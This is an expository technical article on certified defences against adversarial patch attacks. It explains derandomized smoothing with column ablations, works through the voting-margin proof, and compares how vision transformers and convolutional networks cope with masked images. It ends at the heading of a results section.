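# Vision transformers and token dropping for certified defence against adversarial patches

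## Patch attacks and certification by voting over masked images

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers in use are neural networks, and an attacker who knows a network's details can often make it return a wrong class by altering the picture slightly. In much of the research on these attacks, the attacker can change every pixel by an imperceptible amount. In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker changes only a small region but can put anything there, including something plainly visible. A printed sticker on a stop sign is the standard example, because it requires no access to the camera or the software behind it.

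A certified patch defence is a classifier with a procedure that can prove, for some images, that no patch up to a stated size would change the classifier's answer, whatever the patch's position or content. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, proposed one such defence, derandomized smoothing. A network classifies many copies of the image, each masked except for a narrow strip, and the class with the most votes is the answer. They used convolutional networks, then the default for images. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, kept the voting scheme but replaced the convolutional networks with vision transformers, and reported higher accuracy in a fraction of the computing time.

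### What the attacker may do

A certificate holds only against the attacks that its threat model admits, so the model needs stating exactly. Let x be the original image, and let q be a grid of the same size with a 1 at every pixel of some m × m square and a 0 everywhere else. Let z be any image whatever. The attacked image is

x′ = (1 − q) ⊙ x + q ⊙ z,

where ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the square the original pixels survive, and inside it the attacker's pixels replace them. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, who use this formulation, let the attacker choose the position freely, even on top of the object that the picture shows. The attacker knows the network's weights and the defence algorithm, and succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong class. In the defender's favour, there is only one patch, and the defender has an upper bound on its size.

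Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) observe in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that a certificate for m × m squares covers every shape that fits inside one, because an attacker who may rewrite a square may also rewrite only part of it. The certificate does not cover two small stickers at opposite edges of the picture.

Undefended networks have almost no resistance to patch attacks. Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 5,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their patch covered 3% of the pixels, and they optimised its contents over 500 steps. They tried only five random positions per picture, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the attacked pictures. Salman and colleagues add in the published version of their paper that simple patch attacks also break ordinary vision transformers, so changing the architecture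 offers no protection by itself.

### From empirical defences to certificates

The first defences were empirical. Their designers showed that known attacks failed, but proved nothing about unknown ones. Two of these defences cleaned the image before classification. Digital watermarking finds and masks dense regions of pixels with an unusually strong influence on the classifier's error. Local gradient smoothing dampens regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because adversarial patches tend to look like coloured noise.

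Chiang and colleagues tested both defences on ImageNet with adaptive attacks, which are optimised against the network and its cleaning step together. For local gradient smoothing, they included the smoothing in the attack's gradient computation. The masking step of digital watermarking has no usable gradient, so they ran it as normal in the forward pass and treated it as if it did nothing in the backward pass. Against 42 × 42 pixel patches, accuracy with local gradient smoothing was 78% under the ordinary attack and 14% under the adaptive one. With digital watermarking, it fell from 56% to 13%. Against 60 × 60 patches, accuracy under the adaptive attacks was 3% and 5%, respectively. The attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image, which is more restrictive than the threat model above.

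Testing a defence against one particular attack gives only an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst possible attack, and a better attack can always lower that bound. A certificate gives a lower bound that holds against any future attack within the threat model. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a later paper on certified defence, attributes the development of certified patch defences to the failure of empirical ones.

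Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a certified defence classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which it also proves that no patch of a given size can change the answer. Certified accuracy therefore never exceeds clean accuracy, and it applies only to the stated patch size. In use, the true class is unknown, so the certificate establishes only that the answer is stable. Salman and colleagues warn that users might mistake a stable answer for a correct one.

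Chiang and colleagues also built the first certified patch defence. For a given patch position, they let every pixel in the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and computed, layer by layer, intervals that must contain every value the network could produce. If the lowest possible score of the true class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, no patch at that position can succeed. They repeated this for every position. But the intervals widen from layer to layer, and there are many positions to check. A 32 × 32 patch fits into a 224 × 224 image in 193 × 193 = 37,249 ways. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes, the method reached 30.3% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches, with a clean accuracy of only 47.8%. Chiang and colleagues thought it was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

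### Voting over column ablations

Levine and Feizi instead built on randomized smoothing, a family of methods in which a network classifies many noisy versions of an input and the most frequent answer is chosen. In their earlier work, they added noise by deleting all but a few randomly chosen pixels. On the MNIST data set of handwritten digits, the best version kept 45 of 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10^73 ways to choose those pixels, so the method can only sample from them, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

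Scattered pixels are also a poor choice against a patch, because each retained pixel is another chance of hitting it. In Levine and Feizi's example of a 3 × 3 patch in an 8 × 8 image, four independently picked pixels include at least one patch pixel with probability 0.463, compared with 0.25 for a connected 2 × 2 block. They therefore retained connected regions, and got the best results with vertical strips, with square blocks doing somewhat worse.

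A column ablation of an image h pixels high and w pixels wide keeps a strip of b adjacent columns and masks everything else. The strip can start at any column, and if it runs past the right edge, it continues from the left. For example, in an image 224 pixels wide, a 19-pixel strip that starts at column 220 consists of columns 220 to 224 and 1 to 14. There are therefore exactly w possible ablations, and each column is visible in exactly b of them.

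The base classifier is the network that classifies each ablation. It is trained on ablated images because an ordinary network has not been trained to recognise objects from a single strip. For each class c, let n_c(x) be the number of ablations of x that the base classifier assigns to c. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest n_c(x).

Because there are only w ablations, the base classifier can process all of them instead of a random sample, and the counts are exact. This is why the method is called "derandomized". On CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, Levine and Feizi certified 57.36% of validation images with exact counts, against 50.38% when they drew random strips and allowed for sampling error, using the best strip width for each method.

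Increasing the strip width b makes the base classifier's task easier but also makes a strip more likely to touch the patch. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, with a voting rule described below, strips one pixel wide gave 72.58% clean accuracy and 50.94% certified accuracy, while strips four pixels wide gave 84.04% and 58.08%. At eleven pixels, clean accuracy rose to 92.26%, but certified accuracy fell to 45.12%.

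### The proof

The certificate rests on a count of how many ablations one patch can touch. Suppose the patch occupies columns i to i + m − 1, and a strip starts at column j, so that it occupies columns j to j + b − 1. The two overlap exactly when the strip starts no later than the patch ends and ends no earlier than the patch starts:

i − b + 1 ≤ j ≤ i + m − 1.

That range contains m + b − 1 values of j. If some of them lie beyond the left edge of the image, they reappear at the right edge through the wrap-around, and their number stays the same. The patch's height in the picture plays no part, because the strips run from top to bottom. So the largest number of ablations that one patch can touch is

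Δ = m + b − 1.

Now compare the votes on the clean image x with those on the attacked image x′. In every ablation that the patch does not touch, the mask has removed the patch entirely. The ablation of x′ is then identical to the ablation of x, pixel for pixel, and the base classifier returns the same class for both. At most Δ votes can differ. In the worst case all of them belonged to the winner, which gives

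n_c(x′) ≥ n_c(x) − Δ

for the winning class c. For any rival class d, the worst case is that all the touched ablations turn into votes for d:

n_d(x′) ≤ n_d(x) + Δ.

Suppose that c leads every rival on the clean image by more than 2Δ votes, so that n_c(x) > n_d(x) + 2Δ. Subtracting Δ from both sides and combining the three inequalities yields

n_c(x′) ≥ n_c(x) − Δ > n_d(x) + Δ ≥ n_d(x′).

Class c still wins. The factor of two is needed because each ablation the patch touches can switch its vote from c to the rival, which reduces the margin by two. The argument holds wherever the patch lies and whatever it contains, so one comparison of vote counts covers every position and pattern. It also holds for any base classifier that always gives the same answer to the same ablation. Once the votes are counted, the check takes almost no computation.

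Levine and Feizi number the classes and break ties in favour of the lower number. A patch can at worst reduce a lead of exactly 2Δ to a tie, so that lead is enough if c has a lower number than the rival. If c has the higher number, the lead must be at least 2Δ + 1. Salman and colleagues always require a lead of more than 2Δ, which keeps every certificate sound but can leave a borderline image uncertified.

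Levine and Feizi also used a looser form of voting, in which each ablation votes for every class whose score passes a threshold θ, rather than for the top class alone. A strip without usable information may then produce no votes, and an ambiguous one may produce several. The proof still holds because each ablation contributes either 0 or 1 to each class's count, so an ablation that the patch touches can at worst remove one vote from c and add one to d. The threshold raised the best certified accuracy from 22.20% to 53.22% on MNIST, where many strips are entirely black, but only from 57.36% to 58.08% on CIFAR-10, where a strip of a photograph nearly always contains something.

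The test is sound but not tight, so an image that fails it may still be safe. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the test using only the vote totals and ignoring which ablations cast which votes. A patch touches a run of neighbouring ablations and can take only the winner's votes in that run. For example, if 224 ablations split 150 to 74 and Δ = 50, the lead is 76, short of the required 100, so the image is not certified. But if the two classes' votes are spread evenly across the image, any run of 50 contains about 34 votes for the winner. Even if the patch switches all of these to the other class, the winner still leads by roughly 116 to 108. Xiang and colleagues used the position of the votes by masking the most suspicious run for each class before adding up the votes. With Levine and Feizi's network on ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy against patches of 2% of the pixels from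 14.0% to 15.7%, with a small loss in clean accuracy.

### The numbers for ImageNet

Researchers commonly crop ImageNet images to 224 × 224 pixels, and Salman and colleagues use a standard strip width of b = 19 pixels. A 32 × 32 patch covers 2% of an image this size. It can touch Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 ablations, so the winning class must lead by more than 100 of the 224 votes for the prediction to be certified.

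The number of votes the winning class must receive depends on how the other votes are distributed. If they all go to a single rival, n votes for the winner leave 224 − n for the rival, and n − (224 − n) > 100 requires n to be at least 163. That is 73% of the ablations, each of which shows less than a tenth of the picture. If the other votes are spread over many classes, a smaller number is enough, down to 102 when the remaining 122 votes all go to different classes.

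The same arithmetic limits how large a patch the defence can certify against. The lead is at most 224 and the strict test requires it to exceed 2Δ, so Δ can be at most 111. With b = 19, this means m + 18 ≤ 111, or m ≤ 93. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify a prediction against a patch 94 pixels wide. The table gives the requirement for several patch sizes at w = 224 and b = 19.

| Patch side m (pixels) | Share of the image | Δ | Lead must exceed | Winner's votes needed against one rival |
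|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1% | 41 | 82 | 154 |
| 32 | 2% | 50 | 100 | 163 |
| 39 | 3% | 57 | 114 | 170 |
| 93 | 17% | 111 | 222 | 224 |

### The convolutional result of 2020

On CIFAR-10 test images, Levine and Feizi's voting scheme reached 57.58% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches and 83.82% clean accuracy, far above the interval method's 30.3% and 47.8%. On MNIST, the interval method had higher certified accuracy, at 60.4% compared with 52.44% for the voting scheme.

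ImageNet was much harder. With a ResNet-50 as base classifier, strips of 25 pixels and θ = 0.2, Levine and Feizi reported 44.6% clean accuracy and 13.9% certified accuracy against 42 × 42 patches on 1,000 test images. Xiang and colleagues ran the released network on 299 × 299 images and obtained nearly the same result, with 44.4% clean accuracy and 14.0% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the pixels. Certified accuracy was 17.7% for 1% patches and 11.2% for 3% patches. Salman and colleagues also quote Xiang and colleagues' figures, which became the usual baseline.

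An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. The defence gave up more than 30 percentage points of that accuracy to guarantee the answer on about one picture in seven. Levine and Feizi compared this with the 14% accuracy that local gradient smoothing retained under the adaptive attack of Chiang and colleagues. The two results are about equal, but a stronger attack could still lower the empirical figure for local gradient smoothing. Convolutional networks did noticeably better later, when Salman and colleagues retrained them more carefully.

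The computing bill was heavy as well. Salman and colleagues timed a smoothed ResNet-50 on images 224 pixels wide. It took 149.5 seconds for a batch of 1,024 images, where one ordinary pass of the same network over the batch took 0.67 seconds. The ratio is 223, and the reason is plain arithmetic: an image of width 224 has 224 column ablations, each ablation is a full-size picture that happens to be mostly blank, and a convolutional network spends as much work on blank pixels as on any others. The smoothed classifier therefore costs 224 ordinary passes. (The timing and the baseline accuracies belong to different configurations, since the accuracies come from the 299-pixel images.)

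The slowdown can be smaller, though. Xiang and colleagues describe giving the base classifier only the 25 × 299 strip, without the masked surroundings, and they measured 387.9 milliseconds per image against 11.8 for an undefended ResNet-50, a factor of about 33. Their image sizes and timing conditions differ from Salman and colleagues', so the two ratios are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that a good part of the slowdown comes from processing pixels that hold no information.

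### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network consists of layers that slide small filters over the image. A filter often covers 3 × 3 positions, and each of its outputs depends only on the values in that window. The next layer applies its own filters to these outputs, so a value's receptive field, the region of the original image that can influence it, grows with depth. Two successive 3 × 3 filters cover a 5 × 5 region, and further layers extend it. Most such networks end by averaging the final values over all positions and computing the class scores from the average.

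Xiang and colleagues report that the late layers of ResNet-50 have a receptive field of 483 × 483 pixels, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, although pixels near the centre of the field count for much more than those at the edge. This partly explains why undefended networks are vulnerable. A small patch lies within the receptive field of most of the final feature values, and it can make some of them so large that they dominate the average. Derandomized smoothing limits this influence, whatever the base classifier's receptive field, because a patch cannot affect an ablation in which it is fully masked.

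A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square tiles of p × p pixels. With p = 16, a common choice, a 224 × 224 image yields 14 × 14 = 196 tiles. The network converts each tile into a vector, called a token, and adds a second vector, called a position encoding, that records where the tile was in the image. The encoding is necessary because the later layers treat their input as an unordered set.

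Those layers use self-attention. For each token, a self-attention layer computes weights over all the tokens based on their contents, and forms a new vector as the weighted sum of those contents. Information can thus pass between any two tiles in a single layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect distant regions. The attention layers alternate with fully connected layers, which transform each token separately.

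Standard ViTs also include one class token, which does not correspond to any tile. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and takes in information from the other tokens through attention. After the last layer, a classification head turns the class token's vector into a score for each class. A self-attention layer accepts any number of tokens, so the model can still compute these scores when some tiles are missing.

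## Why transformers cope better than convolutional networks when most of an image is missing

A column ablation 19 pixels wide keeps one strip of a 224-pixel-wide image and hides the other 91.5%. The base classifier has to recognise the object from that strip, and the true class loses a vote each time it fails. Salman and colleagues expected transformers to do better because self-attention can concentrate on the visible strip from the first layer, while a convolutional network has to widen its receptive field gradually and processes masked pixels along the way. They presented this explanation as an intuition and tested whether transformers were more accurate. Other researchers have examined the explanation itself, though mostly with networks that had no special training on masked images.

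### Accuracy with blacked-out tiles

In May 2021, some months before the work on smoothed ViTs, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, measured how accurately classifiers label images with parts missing. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into the usual grid of 196 tiles, set every pixel in some of the tiles to zero, and recorded accuracy. They call this "dropping" tiles. Later papers use the word for removing tokens, but here the transformers kept all their tokens, including those of the black tiles.

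The transformers tested came from several families, including DeiT, a group of ViTs trained with heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). DeiT-S, with 22 million parameters, is close in size to ResNet-50, with 23 million. With half of the tiles blacked out at random, DeiT-S classified 70% of the images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. With 80% of the tiles black, DeiT accuracy was still about 60%. With 90% black, DeiT-B, a larger model with 86 million parameters, reached 37%.

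Naseer and colleagues also chose the tiles by content. They used the attention maps of DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, to rank tiles by how much of the foreground they contain, and then blacked out the highest- or lowest-ranked tiles. The percentages in these tests refer to foreground content, not area, and half of the foreground content may lie in a tenth of the pixels. DeiT-B classified 81.7% of intact images correctly and 75.5% with half of the tiles blacked out at random. In the two content-based tests at the 50% level, it reached 68.1% and 71.3%, but the caption that gives these figures mixes up its labels, so it is unclear which figure is for the foreground test. The transformers were more accurate than ResNet-50 in both tests.

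A mask made of 16-pixel tiles could favour transformers, because they divide the image into the same squares. Naseer and colleagues therefore shifted the mask off this grid, and in another test blacked out single pixels. The transformers still outperformed the convolutional networks, although they did better when the mask matched the grid. ViT-L, a very large model trained without DeiT's augmentation, lost a good deal of accuracy when the mask was shifted. The transformers' lead also shrank considerably when the black squares were 56 pixels wide, probably because squares that large hide everything useful from both kinds of network.

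The visible pixels in a column ablation form one connected strip, so scattered black squares are a poor model of it. In a smaller experiment from the same paper that more closely resembles a column ablation, Naseer and colleagues shrank each picture to 128 × 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 × 224 image. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. The whole object is still visible, at a lower resolution, so the black surroundings and smaller scale are enough to make an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify nearly all the images.

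### What a mask does inside each network

A convolutional filter processes black pixels in the same way as any others. Its output is constant where its window lies wholly inside the mask, but that constant depends on the layer's learned offsets and need not be zero. A window that straddles the mask's edge contains an abrupt jump from picture to black, much like the outline of a dark object. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, held the central square of a dog photograph at zero through the early layers of ResNet-50 and found a line of high activations along the top of the square. They suspect that the jump triggers filters that respond to edges.

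Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Designing BERT for Convolutional Networks* that a filter centred on a masked position returns a non-zero value as soon as its window touches a visible pixel. Each layer therefore spreads picture content further into the masked area, and after many layers the outline of the mask has disappeared. Masked pixels also affect the values computed at visible positions, and in narrow strips this happens early. In ResNet-50, the receptive field is 19 pixels wide after the first of its 16 residual blocks (groups of filters with a shortcut around them) and 27 pixels wide after the second. From the second block onwards, every newly computed value based on a 19-pixel strip also depends on masked pixels.

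The same gradual growth of the receptive field means that a convolutional network combines distant visible parts late. By the count that gives 483 pixels for the final layers, ResNet-50's receptive field does not reach the full height of a 224-pixel image until the eleventh block, so no value computed before that block can combine the top of a strip with the bottom.

ResNet-50 ends by averaging a 7 × 7 map in which each cell corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels of the image. A visible strip 19 pixels wide lies under one or two of the map's seven columns, so at least 35 of the 49 cells lie over masked pixels. However, the damage seems to arise early in the network, and averaging may be the lesser difficulty. When Naseer and colleagues set a random 75% of the values in this last map to zero, ResNet-50 still classified 73.57% of the images correctly. When they did the same to only 25% of the values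 entering the first group of residual blocks, accuracy fell to 0.14%. This is an imperfect comparison with masking, because blacked-out regions of an image do not produce exact zeros in the last map.

In a transformer, each tile becomes a token by itself, so the token of a fully visible tile contains nothing from its masked neighbours. The attention layer then derives its weights α_ij from scores s_ij, which rate how relevant token j is to token i:

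α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik).

The attention weights for each token add up to one. If the black tiles get low scores, they contribute almost nothing. If the network deletes their tokens, it normalises the weights over the remaining tokens only, so they still add up to one. The network adds the position encodings before any deletion, so the remaining tokens keep their places in the image. The class token gathers information through the same kind of weights, so the final step does not have to average over empty areas.

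Some evidence suggests that trained transformers do behave like this. Naseer and colleagues blacked out random tiles of images and averaged DeiT-B's attention maps over the ImageNet validation set. They found that the early layers attended to all areas and the deeper layers mainly to the visible ones. They also compared the final features of each intact image with those of its half-blackened copy, and found a correlation of 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50.

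Naseer and colleagues attribute the robustness to this flexible, content-dependent attention, which they call a dynamic receptive field. They reached that conclusion partly by excluding alternatives, including the possibility that position encodings let the network reconstruct the missing layout from a few tiles. They found that DeiT models tolerated shuffled tiles better than convolutional networks did, and that a transformer without position encodings still performed reasonably well. Naseer and colleagues did not test whether altering the attention mechanism would remove the robustness.

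One of their results fits the account less well. Swin was also far more robust than ResNet-50, even though this transformer computes attention within small windows of the image and so cannot link distant tiles in its first layer. It also averages all its tokens at the end, including those from empty regions, instead of using a class token. Local attention may have been enough because scattered masks probably leave some visible tiles in every window. In a column ablation most windows would be entirely black, so the result does not show how much global attention matters there.

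### Missingness bias

Low accuracy on masked images could mean that too few pixels remain, but Jain, Salman and colleagues argue in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) that convolutional networks also draw false conclusions from the mask. They studied debugging tools that hide parts of an image to find out which parts influenced a classifier's answer. These tools assume that a hidden region has no influence of its own, and they call a violation of this assumption missingness bias.

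They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. Both networks were trained with the same basic augmentation, random crops and horizontal flips, so DeiT's heavier augmentation could not account for a difference. They removed 16 × 16 tiles step by step, in random order or in order of importance, by blacking out the tiles for ResNet-50 and deleting the tokens for ViT-S.

When half of the tiles were blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the pictures, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a grid of scattered black squares somewhat resembles. ViT-S spread its predictions about as evenly across classes as it did on intact images. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least important tiles first, which should have removed little information. They then measured how closely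 each changed prediction was related to the original one in WordNet, a database of word meanings. With a quarter of the image black, ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated to the picture, while those of ViT-S tended to remain close in meaning, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

The bias appeared whether the mask was black, the average colour of the data set, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the hidden regions reduced the bias but left some of their content visible. Very large squares also reduced it. The bias also appeared in other convolutional networks, including VGG-16, InceptionV3 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes.

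The main comparison changes both the architecture and the way tiles are hidden. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with the tiles blacked out and all tokens kept. The model was still much less biased than ResNet-50, and deleting the tokens for the hidden tiles reduced the bias further. So a good part of the advantage comes from how a transformer processes black tiles, and a smaller part comes from being able to leave them out.

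Even so, vision transformers can develop missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a ViT-B/16 to detect tumours in brain scans, then blacked out tiles without dropping their tokens. The network's answers shifted towards "healthy", even when the tumour remained visible. They corrected the shift without changing the network, by replacing its vector of output scores z with Wz + b. They fitted W and b so that the corrected answer on a masked scan agreed with the network's answer on the intact one. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial distortion of the output, which suggests that the network had still extracted the relevant information from the visible tiles. Their image experiments involve medical tasks and no convolutional network. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, W and b would have about a million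 entries, and they warn of overfitting when there are many classes.

### Carrying the mask through a convolutional network

If convolutional networks fail because they process the mask as though it were part of the picture, then a network that knows which positions are masked should do better. Balasubramanian and Feizi built one in November 2022. (Feizi was also an author of derandomized smoothing.) Their method, layer masking, works on an existing network without retraining it. Each layer receives the feature map x together with a mask m, which is 1 at visible positions and 0 elsewhere. For a convolutional or pooling layer whose window is k positions wide, the method

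1. sets all masked positions of x to zero;
2. fills the masked positions next to the border with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeats this k times, so that the border no longer forms an edge;
3. applies the layer as usual;
4. computes the mask for the next layer, in which an output position counts as visible if its window contained at least one visible position.

Where a shortcut adds two feature maps, a position counts as visible only if it is visible in both. The network divides the final average by the fraction of the map that is visible, so empty cells do not dilute it.

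Balasubramanian and Feizi measure the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of the image removed, which is the average accuracy over all removal rates from 0 to 1. When they removed 16 × 16 tiles in random order, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.181 with black masks, 0.240 with grey masks and 0.577 with layer masking. With layer masking, its accuracy stayed above 70% with up to half of the tiles removed. Naseer and colleagues had measured 0.1% for ResNet-50 and 70% for DeiT-S with half of the image removed. Layer masking therefore appears to close most of the gap at moderate removal rates, as far as the two separate experiments can be compared. DeiT models were still more robust than ResNet-50 with layer masking in Balasubramanian and Feizi's own tests, although they report this only as curves, without giving the area for DeiT.

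They also tested the method's components separately, this time averaging over several mask shapes and removal orders. Black masks scored 0.388, grey masks 0.440 and full layer masking 0.560. Without step 2, layer masking scored only 0.450, so most of its improvement over grey masks came from smoothing away the false edge. Masking only the first half of the layers scored 0.510, more than half of that improvement, which agrees with Naseer and colleagues' finding that early damage is the worst. On random tiles, partial convolution, an older technique that increases the weight of outputs at the border, scored 0.192, hardly better than a black mask.

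Sparse convolution is another way to keep the mask intact. Tian and colleagues used a version that computes an output only where the centre of the filter's window lies on a visible position, so the masked area stays the same size from layer to layer. They used it to pretrain ResNet and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, by hiding 60% of each image and having the network reconstruct it. In principle this cuts the computation by 60%. They measured a smaller saving in memory for ResNet-50, about 23%.

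After pretraining, they returned to ordinary convolution and tested the networks on intact images, so their results do not show how well a sparse network classifies masked ones. The results do show that a convolutional network can skip masked regions. The advantage left to transformers is convenience, because a transformer needs only a shorter list of tokens, while a convolutional network needs special versions of its layers.

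Engineers still find this adaptation necessary. *A Large Convolutional Neural Network for Clinical Target and Multi-organ Segmentation* (2025) uses sparse convolution to pretrain a network for medical scans. It also changes the normalisation layers, which rescale a feature map by its mean and variance, so that they compute both from visible positions alone. Otherwise the empty regions would distort the values in the visible ones. *Structure-Guided Mixed Masked Pretraining and Spatial Continuity Regularization* (2026) describes a simpler scheme for a network that finds defects in circuit boards. It shrinks the mask to the size of each stage's feature map and suppresses the responses at masked positions. For transformers, researchers treat it as settled that deleting a token amounts to true absence. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision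 Transformers*, cite Jain and colleagues for this claim and delete single tokens to measure their influence.

### The influence of training

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested a ResNet-50 trained partly on pictures with grey regions. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for both networks when tiles are removed at random or starting with the most important.

| Treatment of removed tiles | Ordinary ResNet-50, random | Ordinary ResNet-50, most important first | ResNet-50 trained with grey regions, random | ResNet-50 trained with grey regions, most important first |
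|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.651 | 0.612 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.723 | 0.624 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.605 | 0.540 |

For the network trained with grey regions, painting the tiles grey worked better than layer masking did with either that network or the ordinary one. Training with masks can therefore help more than changing the layers. The improvement carried over to black masks, even though the masks in training were grey. The two networks' training also differed in other ways, so the grey regions may not account for all of the improvement.

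Surprisingly, the table also shows that the ordinary ResNet-50 did worse when random tiles were black than when the most important ones were. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the important tiles usually lie together and form one connected black area, whereas random tiles produce the maze pattern. Column ablations also avoid that pattern, because they leave a connected visible area with straight edges. The severe failures on random tiles therefore probably exaggerate how poorly a convolutional network copes with derandomized smoothing.

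Jain and colleagues also trained new copies of both networks with half of the tiles removed from every training image, again blacking them out for ResNet-50 and deleting their tokens for ViT-S. The retrained ResNet-50 kept its original answers much more often than the ordinary one as more tiles were removed. Retraining made almost no difference for ViT-S.

Suitable training can still improve how well transformers handle missing parts of an image. *MixPro* (2023) introduces an augmentation that combines training images using masks, and this made DeiT-S more accurate at every level of occlusion in Naseer and colleagues' test.

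Newer convolutional networks narrow the gap further. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) repeated the random test with ConvNeXt and Swin models of matching sizes. ConvNeXt kept much of its accuracy and was only slightly behind Swin even with more than half of the image missing, but it fell well behind when more was missing. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) found the same order. In the most severe setting of one test, accuracy fell from 96.7% to about 1% for ResNet-50, from 97.2% to 58% for the smallest ConvNeXt and from 96.1% to 77% for ViT-S, while the smallest Swin still reached 88%. The high starting values suggest that the images were easier than the full validation set. Neither comparison separates the effect of ConvNeXt's architecture from that of its training, but both show that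 ResNet-50's collapse is not typical of all convolutional networks and that a gap remains when very little of the image is visible, as in a column ablation.

### After training on ablations

Derandomized smoothing differs from most of these experiments because its base classifiers train on ablations, which removes much of the missingness bias. The network sees a black surround in every training image, so black surrounds are familiar input. The mask cannot resemble a crossword, and it cannot give misleading hints about the class, because every image produces the same set of strip positions. Missingness bias is therefore a good explanation of why an ordinary ResNet-50 fails on masked images, but a weak one of why a smoothed ResNet-50 has lower certified accuracy than a smoothed ViT.

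A difference still remains after such training. Salman and colleagues trained ViT-S and ResNet-50 on column ablations, and ViT-S was up to 12 percentage points more accurate on them. Its lead on whole images is about four points, so better general performance probably does not explain the whole difference.

The false edges at the border of the mask probably matter less after training. With strips of constant width, the two edges are always the same distance apart, so a network can learn to discount them. Transformers also have to deal with these edges, because a 19-pixel strip never fits a grid of 16-pixel tiles exactly. At three out of four starting positions, every tile the strip touches is partly black. Transformers did not face this difficulty in the experiments that removed whole tiles. A trained network should also be able to handle averaging over empty cells, because the visible share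 of the image is nearly the same in every ablation and the last layer can adjust its scale to it.

Training cannot change the size of a filter's window, so a convolutional network still needs many layers to connect the two ends of a strip, and from an early stage part of each filter's window covers masked pixels. Attention has neither limitation. The slow growth of the receptive field is therefore the most plausible proposed cause of the remaining accuracy gap, but the evidence is indirect, and Swin's robustness with only local attention is a reason for caution.

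Even after learning to ignore masked pixels, an ordinary convolutional network wastes computation processing all of them, whereas a transformer can drop the corresponding tokens. Salman and colleagues report that dropping them barely changes accuracy once the transformer has been trained on ablated images, so the benefit in a certified defence is speed.

A direct test would be to train a ResNet with layer masking or sparse convolution on column ablations and compare it with a ViT trained in the same way. The certificate would remain valid because the ResNet's output would still depend only on the visible strip. None of the studies above ran this test, although Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that better masking could help patch defences. It is therefore uncertain how much of the remaining gap is due to the transformer architecture and how much to ResNet-50 in particular. A 2022 comparison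 in which a ResNeXt, another convolutional network, did well adds to this uncertainty.

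## The 2021 result: a vision transformer as the voting classifier

Salman and colleagues released their results in October 2021 and presented them at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2022. They kept Levine and Feizi's certificate unchanged and varied the base classifier. The certificate depends only on the vote counts, so with the strip width fixed, certified accuracy can rise only if the new network classifies more strips correctly, or if its correct votes fall more often on images where the vote is close to the required lead.

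### Networks and training

Salman and colleagues compared three vision transformers with three residual networks, a type of convolutional network. They paired ViT-T (5 million parameters) with ResNet-18 (12 million), ViT-S (22 million) with ResNet-50 (26 million), and ViT-B (86 million) with WRN-101-2 (126 million), a 101-layer residual network with wider layers than usual. The convolutional network is larger in every pair, so greater size cannot explain a lead for the transformer.

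Salman and colleagues downloaded the six networks, already trained to classify whole ImageNet images, and trained them for another 30 epochs (passes through the training set) on column ablations. For each training image, they took a random crop, sometimes flipped it horizontally, varied its colours, and then masked everything outside a column 19 pixels wide. This training took about two days on one V100 graphics processor for the largest network and a few hours for the smallest ones.

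Levine and Feizi had added extra colour channels so that a masked pixel had a value no real pixel can have. Salman and colleagues simply set masked pixels to zero and still replicated the earlier results. This makes a masked pixel look the same as a black one, but it does not affect the proof.

Early stopping made a larger difference. When the ResNets trained for too long on ablations, they overfitted, fitting the training strips more closely but becoming much less accurate on test images. Salman and colleagues therefore used an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for every ResNet. They put the gain in certified accuracy at nearly 10%. Their final ResNet-50 scores only four to six percentage points above the 14.0% they quote for Levine and Feizi's network, depending on the strip width.

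The models in each pair also differ in their pretraining. The transformers were DeiT models, which were pretrained with heavy augmentation, while the ResNets came from TorchVision, a standard software library. Some of the transformers' lead may therefore come from their pretraining.

### Results on ImageNet

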